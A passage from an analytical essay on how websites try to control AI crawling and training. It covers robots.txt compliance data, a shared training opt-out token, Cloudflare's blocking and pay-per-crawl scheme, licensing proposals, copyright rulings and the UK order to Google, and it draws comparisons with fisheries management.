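| Anthropic's ClaudeBot | 48% | 100% | 100% |
| Amazon's Amazonbot | 97% | 100% | 100% |
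| OpenAI's GPTBot | 63% | 31% | 100% |
| OpenAI's ChatGPT-User | 91% | 13% | 100% |
| Perplexity's PerplexityBot | 93% | 90% | 20% |
| Apple's Applebot | 84% | 44% | 4% |
| ByteDance's Bytespider | 40% | 0% | 3% |
| Chrome running without a visible window | 4% | 28% | 1% |

The scores for waiting are the least informative, because many crawlers leave 30 seconds between pages anyway. The full ban separates the crawlers much more clearly. An earlier, smaller test by Liu, Luo and colleagues found the same split. Of the seven AI crawlers that visited their site, six had promised to follow robots.txt and did, while Bytespider had made no promise and ignored it. Such a promise doesn't guarantee compliance, though, since Apple also says that Applebot follows the file. Some of the apparent disobedience may come from impostors using a known crawler's name.

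The last row of the table, for Chrome run without a window, matters most for a site that wants to stop collection altogether, because scrapers that don't identify themselves commonly use this tool. It made 8,365 visits to the university's 36 websites over 40 days, while GPTBot made 1,225. Not all of those visits were for AI, but a developer whose own crawler obeys robots.txt can still buy text from a company that ignores it. In that case, refusing the developer's crawler shifts the collection to another company and hides it from the site's owner.

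Crawlers can also miss a ban or detect it late. Of the 47 crawlers in the full-ban test, 15 never checked robots.txt. Fewer than 40 percent of AI assistants and AI search crawlers checked it again within a week, by which time a news article may have lost most of its value.

Compliance in 2025 also doesn't guarantee compliance in later years. ChatGPT-User obeyed the full ban in Kim and colleagues' test, but in 2026 Fox reported that most programs that fetch pages for users ignore robots.txt. *terms.txt* (2026), which proposes a replacement for robots.txt, cites an August 2025 investigation in which Cloudflare found that Perplexity used undeclared names and changing networks to fetch pages from sites that had refused its declared crawler.

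So robots.txt lets owners count and identify only the crawlers that are honest about who they are. Owners also can't use it to set a price or to check that a program calling itself GPTBot belongs to OpenAI. They name GPTBot more often than any other AI crawler, both to refuse it and to admit it, and *terms.txt* treats this as evidence that owners are trying to negotiate through a file that was not built for it.

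### A shared opt-out from training

A site owner who wants to refuse training has had to list every developer's crawler and keep the list up to date. In January 2025 the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) set up a working group, called AI Preferences, to find a simpler method. The group planned to finish by that September but did not. According to the IETF's *Enabling Publishers to Express Preferences for AI Crawlers* (2025), several participants objected that AI is a technique, not a purpose. Search engines use it throughout their systems, so a site that refused "AI" might also be refusing search. The group's editors then proposed separate preferences for training a foundation model, for using a page in AI output, and for search, which they defined as output that links to the source and shows only word-for-word excerpts.

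The group was still arguing about these definitions when, on 30 October 2026, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI each announced that they would honour a single training opt-out. Kevin Kelley, an engineer at Anthropic, had written the specification and submitted it to the IETF the same day. It uses an ordinary robots.txt entry with a special name in place of a crawler's. The draft gives this example:

```
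User-Agent: __usage_ai-training
Disallow: /
Allow: /press-kit/
```

The token `__usage_ai-training` refers to any company's use of the text for AI training, not to a particular crawler. The second line disallows training on the whole site, and the third makes an exception for the press kit. Where two rules cover the same page, the one with the longer path applies, so developers may train only on pages in the press kit.

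Sasson (2026) explains in *Google, Microsoft and OpenAI will honour one AI training opt-out* that a general entry applying to every crawler does not count as an opt-out. A site has to include the specific token in its file, or it has expressed no preference about training. The token also has no effect on fetching. A developer may still download every page and then leave it out of the training data, so the load on the server is the same as before.

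Violations of a rule about how pages are used are harder to detect than violations of an ordinary refusal to be crawled. An owner who bans GPTBot can check the server's log for later visits, but nobody outside OpenAI can see which pages go into a training run. Such a rule would leave crawling itself unlimited and rely on developers to report what they had used. One possible advantage is that developers could apply it to copies they already hold, which a refusal to serve pages can't affect. However, OpenAI's *Making it easier for websites to express AI training preferences* contains no commitment about old copies.

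The companies gave different starting dates and attach different consequences to the token.

| Company | When it will honour the token | What else the token affects |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | From 1 February 2027 | Nothing; grounding has its own setting |
| Google | 2027 | Grounding in Gemini Apps, unless the site has a separate rule for Google-Extended |
| OpenAI | "In the coming months" | Nothing; existing crawler rules stay in force |
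| Anthropic | Work has started, no date given | Nothing announced |

Google-Extended is Google's own robots.txt name for its AI uses. *Google Also Adopts New AI Training Control* (Schwartz, 2026) quotes Google's explanation that it will treat the token as a refusal of Google-Extended, which covers both training Gemini and supplying pages to Gemini as it answers. Sasson found no way to refuse training at Google and keep the links in Gemini's answers, so an owner who wants the visitors those links bring has a reason not to opt out. Google's search results, including its AI Overviews, have separate controls.

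Microsoft lets site owners set separate rules for AI training and for grounding AI search. Schwartz (2026), in *Microsoft Bing Separates AI Training From AI Search Grounding With New Controls*, lists a setting for each, plus a limited option that allows Microsoft's own products to use a page but not the grounding service it sells to others. But Microsoft will stop honoring two older tags that sites have used to refuse AI uses, NoArchive and NoCache, on 1 March 2027. Sasson points out that once Microsoft finds a new preference anywhere on a site, it ignores the old tags on the rest. A publisher that moved 50 of its 1,000 tagged pages to the new settings would immediately lose protection on the other 950.

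### What the opt-out leaves open

Kelley's specification is what the IETF calls an individual draft, which expires on 3 May 2027 unless he renews it. Anybody can submit one, and people submit over 1,000 a year (Cooper 2026, *What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means*). The working group has agreed to pursue two other drafts. One of them, Keller and Thomson (2026), *A Vocabulary For Expressing AI Usage Preferences*, contains the definition of AI training that the token uses. Cooper, who directs the Knight-Georgetown Institute, a technology policy centre, thinks the token could become the standard in practice anyway, because the four companies account for nearly all of the web search market and a large part of the AI market. The token's main advantage is that existing crawlers can read it with little change.

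Abu-Fadel quotes Alex Springer of SPUR, a coalition of publishers working on standards, who called adopting a draft before the IETF had reviewed it "the antithesis" of the standards process. Springer also objects to permitting training until an owner refuses.

That default probably matters more than the wording of the token. *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO* examined the robots.txt files of 569 young software and finance companies in October 2026. Only 18 refused any training crawler, and 467 did not mention AI crawlers at all. The study comes from a company that sells help with AI visibility, and start-ups want attention more than news publishers do. Even so, if most owners have never written a rule about AI, few will add a new token. Under an opt-in rule, the same sites would be closed to training. The default would therefore decide whether most of the web is open to training, even though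 hardly any owners had expressed a view.

The token covers neither search nor grounding. Cooper finds the omission of search notable, since Google and Microsoft could have used the working group's almost settled definition of search to let a site accept search and refuse training in a few lines. The omission of grounding matters more, because websites seem to lose more readers to AI answers than to training. The working group has not agreed on how to define grounding.

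Meta has not committed to the token and has pursued access through contracts instead. Its new commercial terms would have let it crawl and train on the websites of businesses that use its products, but Meta removed training from that clause and kept the permission to crawl, according to Southern (2026) in *Meta Drops Training From Its Crawl Clause And Keeps The Crawl*. Publishers then organised against the terms, and Meta postponed them by a month, according to Guaglione (2026) in *Meta delays rollout of updated commercial terms amid publishers' collective pushback*. A shop or newspaper that depends on Meta for customers can't easily refuse such terms alone, which may be why the publishers acted together.

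Paul Bannister of Raptive, an advertising company that works with publishers, calls the token "window dressing" in Abu-Fadel's article. The four companies have not promised to stop buying text from third-party scrapers or using Common Crawl. If a recipe site adds the token but admits Common Crawl's crawler to help researchers, Common Crawl may copy the recipes without breaking any rule, and a developer can download them without visiting the site. The opt-out would work only if the developer checked the site's preference before training on the copy.

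European law may give the token some force that it lacks elsewhere. EU copyright law allows companies to mine text and data for commercial purposes from pages they can lawfully access, unless the rights holder has opted out. For online work, the opt-out should be machine-readable. But owners have had too many ways to opt out. The IPTC, which sets technical standards for the news industry, counts at least ten in *AI preferences and opt-out signals*. Publishers have adopted these unevenly, and the signals sometimes conflict. Most of the largest American and European model developers have also signed an EU code of practice that commits them to follow machine-readable preferences. Meta, which is also missing from the token, declined to sign the code in 2025.

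### Blocking by default

A site owner who doesn't trust crawlers to honor requests can set the server to refuse them pages. Doing this well takes skill that most small sites lack, so they rely on companies such as Cloudflare. In July 2025 Cloudflare (2025) offered to write its customers' robots.txt files and to block AI bots only on pages with ads. It also began asking new customers whether to allow AI crawlers, with blocking as the default. On 15 September 2026 it introduced another set of default rules.

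Defaults may have more effect than the shared token because they apply even to owners who never open the settings page. Chen and colleagues attribute to Cloudflare's default about 12 percentage points of the rate at which the less popular sites they tested refused training crawlers. Cloudflare served about half of those sites, so the default would account for refusals at roughly a quarter of its customers in the sample.

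Such blocking is the nearest thing the web has to enforceable exclusion, and it slows collection by crawlers that identify themselves. But a crawler can often avoid it by identifying itself as Chrome, although Cloudflare tries to detect such disguises from other signs, such as a visitor's network and behaviour. A developer that respects the block goes without text that a competitor can get by hiring a scraper.

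Blocks on crawling also hurt older firms less than newer ones, because a firm that has already copied a site loses access only to new and changed pages. A catch limit on an overfished stock restrains every boat from then on, but a block on crawling leaves some developers with the pages they have already copied.

### Charging for a page

Since July 2025 Cloudflare has also been testing a scheme called pay per crawl. A site owner sets a single price per request. When a crawler requests a page without offering to pay, the server returns the standard "payment required" code and the price. If the crawler asks again and accepts the price, Cloudflare delivers the page, charges the developer and passes the money on to the owner. Crawlers must prove their identity with a cryptographic signature to take part. The scheme can therefore count requests and identify who makes them, which robots.txt can't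 do.

Charging for crawling would earn most sites little. At a hypothetical price of one cent a page, a developer crawling at the pace of Common Crawl's November snapshot, about four pages a day from an average host, would pay that host $1.20 a month. Ten such developers would pay it $12 a month. One developer would pay $22 million for all 2.2 billion pages in the snapshot, which a large company could afford and a university probably couldn't.

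An owner also can't raise the price very far. Advanced scraping services cost at most about 2.25 cents a page, according to TollBit. If an owner asks five cents, a developer can save money by hiring a scraper, unless it values a clean legal record at more than the difference. The price owners can charge therefore depends on how well they can keep scrapers out.

A fee per request should do more to cut repeated fetching. In the earlier example, a system that refreshes a news article every 15 minutes fetches it 96 times a day. At one cent per fetch, that costs 96 cents a day, while refreshing it hourly would cost 24 cents. Many developers would accept a slightly older copy. The server would handle fewer requests, much as a landing tax reduces fishing, but the owner's fee income would also fall by three-quarters.

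The fee is also not tied to the number of readers a page loses. The page in the earlier example answers 1,000 questions a day and loses 360 visits to AI answers. If the AI system stores a copy and fetches the page ten times a day, the owner receives ten cents a day. If each lost visit would have earned one cent from advertising, the owner loses $3.60 a day.

Really Simple Licensing (RSL), which a group of publishers and technology companies launched in September 2025, lets site owners set terms for the use of their text. A site adds a line to robots.txt that points to a licence file, where the owner can offer the text for free, ask for credit, or charge by subscription, per crawl, or each time an AI answer uses the text. In the example, a fee of 0.36 cents per answer would replace the lost advertising revenue. Reddit, Yahoo and Medium were early supporters, and an associated body, the RSL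 Collective, would negotiate for its members much as ASCAP does for songwriters.

However, only the developer can count its answers, so an owner would have to trust the developer's figures or win the right to inspect its records. In the FAO's experience with catch limits, fishermen under-reported their catches. RSL also started without a commitment from any large AI developer, and until buyers join, a price in a licence file is only a request.

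There is little public evidence that either scheme has led to actual payments. The payment codes returned to AI crawler names in Chen and colleagues' test show offers to sell, not sales. Blocking seems to have helped some large publishers reach ordinary contracts. Neil Vogel, who runs the magazine publisher People Inc., said in 2025 that blocking crawlers through Cloudflare had brought AI companies into negotiations, and the company announced a pay-per-use deal with Microsoft that November. One executive's account is weak evidence that the blocks caused the deal, but it fits the theory that sellers must be able to exclude crawlers before they can charge them, and that the first sellers to benefit will be those worth the time it takes to negotiate.

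### What the book cases settled

The largest known payment to writers came from a lawsuit over pirated books. In June 2025, Judge Alsup ruled in *Bartz v. Anthropic* that training on books and scanning printed copies the company had bought were fair use, but keeping a permanent library of pirated copies was not. That September, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the piracy claims and to destroy the pirated files.

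The settlement covers about half a million works, at roughly $3,000 each. Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million copies, but some were duplicates, and authors could claim only for books with a standard identifying number and a timely US copyright registration. If a printed copy of each covered book had cost $15, Anthropic could have bought them all for about $7.5 million, or 1/200 of the settlement. The ruling gives developers a strong reason to stop using pirate libraries.

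Judge Alsup allowed a developer to buy a second-hand book, scan it and train on it, which gives the developer less reason to buy a licence. The author earns nothing from the second-hand sale. The ruling therefore changed where Anthropic could get books without limiting how many it could use. The settlement, however, charged Anthropic for copies it had already made, which no crawling rule does.

Two days after Alsup's decision, Judge Chhabria ruled for Meta on narrower grounds in *Kadrey v. Meta*. He thought that training on protected books without permission would be illegal in many circumstances, because a model can flood the market with competing works. The 13 authors who sued lost because they had not produced evidence of that harm, and the decision bound only them. Alsup had rejected the market-flooding argument, comparing it to a complaint that teaching children to write well creates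 more competing authors.

Both judges refused to count the licence fees that authors might have earned from training as a harm, which is awkward for people who want a market in training data. Chhabria considered the argument for counting them circular, since authors can lose such fees only if they already had a right to them. If higher courts agree, developers will pay for access, speed or lower legal risk, but not because the law requires it.

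Uncertainty about whether courts will make developers pay still supports some licence prices. If a developer thinks there is a 20 percent chance that a court will one day make it pay $3,000 for a book, avoiding that risk is worth $600. It would accept a licence at $500 but refuse one at $5,000, the price Microsoft paid for each HarperCollins title. If the chance rose to 50 percent, the developer would pay up to $1,500. A single appeal could therefore change what writers can charge. One such appeal followed a February 2025 decision by Judge Stephanos Bibas that Ross Intelligence had no fair-use defence for copying Thomson Reuters' legal summaries to build a competing research tool. That tool didn't generate text, so it is unclear how far the case applies to chatbots.

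Owners of ordinary web pages can infer very little from these cases about what they could collect. Book authors often register their copyright, but few bloggers or forum members do. American law generally requires American authors to register before they can sue, and it allows fixed damages only for works registered in time. Without them, a blogger would have to prove an actual loss, which might be a few cents a post. A crawler that reads an open page has also not taken it from a pirate library, so the page's owner could not use the argument that cost Anthropic $1.5 billion.

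### The order to Google

Google uses the same crawler for its AI summaries and its search results, so a publisher could not block it from one without also blocking it from the other. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) set out to separate the two uses. It designated Google as having strategic market status in search in October 2025 and opened a consultation on new rules in January 2026. According to Search Engine Journal, Google said that day that it was "exploring" an opt-out from AI search features, and by March it was "developing" one. By June the CMA had imposed a binding requirement and Google was testing the opt-out, PPC Land reports.

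The control is a setting in Search Console, Google's service for managing how sites appear in its results. PPC Land describes it as a single choice for the whole site. Google includes the site in AI Overviews, AI Mode and the AI features of Google Discover unless the owner opts out, and it is releasing the setting to some owners before others. In *New opportunities, control and insights for website owners*, Google presents the change as a response to publishers and to its discussions with regulators, including the CMA.

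The order meets several of the fisheries conditions better than any other measure here. It covers one known taker, Google, which the CMA can fine up to 10 percent of its worldwide turnover. Counting is less complete. Google's new reports show owners how often their pages appear in AI features, but the CMA says in its notes that Google should also show clicks, click rates and figures separate from ordinary search. Owners who lack this data have to decide whether to leave the AI summaries without knowing how many visits the summaries bring in or take away.

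Even a well-informed publisher may gain nothing by being the only one to leave a search summary. Suppose ten publishers cover the same story and people search for it 1,000 times. In Agarwal and Sen's experiment, people made 0.38 clicks per search with a summary and 0.61 without one, and about 8 percent of clicks went to links inside the summary. Assume the ten publishers divide all the clicks equally, except that only those who stay in the summary share the clicks on its links.

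| What the ten publishers do | Clicks for each one that stays | Clicks for each one that leaves |
|---|---|---|
| All stay | 38 | – |
| One leaves | 38 | 35 |
| Nine leave | 65 | 35 |
| All leave, so no summary appears | – | 61 |

Whatever the others do, each publisher gets more clicks by staying. If the other nine have left, the last one gets 65 clicks by staying and 61 by leaving. So all ten stay and get 38 each, though they would each get 61 if they all left. These numbers are illustrative, but the same incentives ruin open-access fisheries, where boats are in the publishers' position. A right that each publisher holds separately doesn't solve this problem. An agreement among publishers might, if competition law allowed one, and so might an opt-in rule requiring Google to get each publisher's consent.

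The order also does not change how much Google collects. Google still crawls the same pages for search, and its rivals still have to ask for access that Google gets by default. Google's advantage would shrink only if regulators made it use separate crawlers or if site owners admitted other companies on the same terms.

### Licences set by law

Some governments would replace owners' right to refuse with a right to payment. In December 2025 a committee set up by India's Department for Promotion of Industry and Internal Trade proposed a mandatory licence for AI training. Developers could train on any protected work they had lawfully obtained, and authors could not refuse. Developers would owe royalties once they earned money from their models, at rates set by a government-appointed committee. A single non-profit body would collect the royalties and distribute them through organisations that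 represent rights holders. Nasscom, which represents India's technology industry, dissented and asked for an exception allowing data mining without payment.

Like the European levy that Open Future wants, the Indian plan would not slow collection, but it would burden newcomers less than blocks or crawl fees would. Indian regulators would also need a rule for deciding how much of a worldwide company's revenue belongs to India.

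European law still relies on the opt-out. Voluntary collective licences, which the European Parliament favours, have begun where collecting societies already exist. In September 2025 the Swedish music society STIM introduced a licence that lets AI companies train on its members' songs in return for fees and a share of revenue. Brazil's Senate passed a bill in December 2024 that would require developers to pay rights holders for training. The bill is closer to India's approach but keeps more of the owner's right to refuse.

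All of these plans need somebody to distribute the money, and the existing organisations mostly represent musicians, book authors and publishers. Suppose a fund raises $100 million and divides it equally among two million songs and books registered with a society. Each earns $50, but a forum answer that helped to train every model on the market earns nothing, because nobody registered it. Registering a billion forum posts and web pages as well would cut the payment to about ten cents each, less than it would cost to find most of their writers. Alaska's council faced a milder version of this problem with halibut, and it gave the quota to the boat owners rather than the crews.
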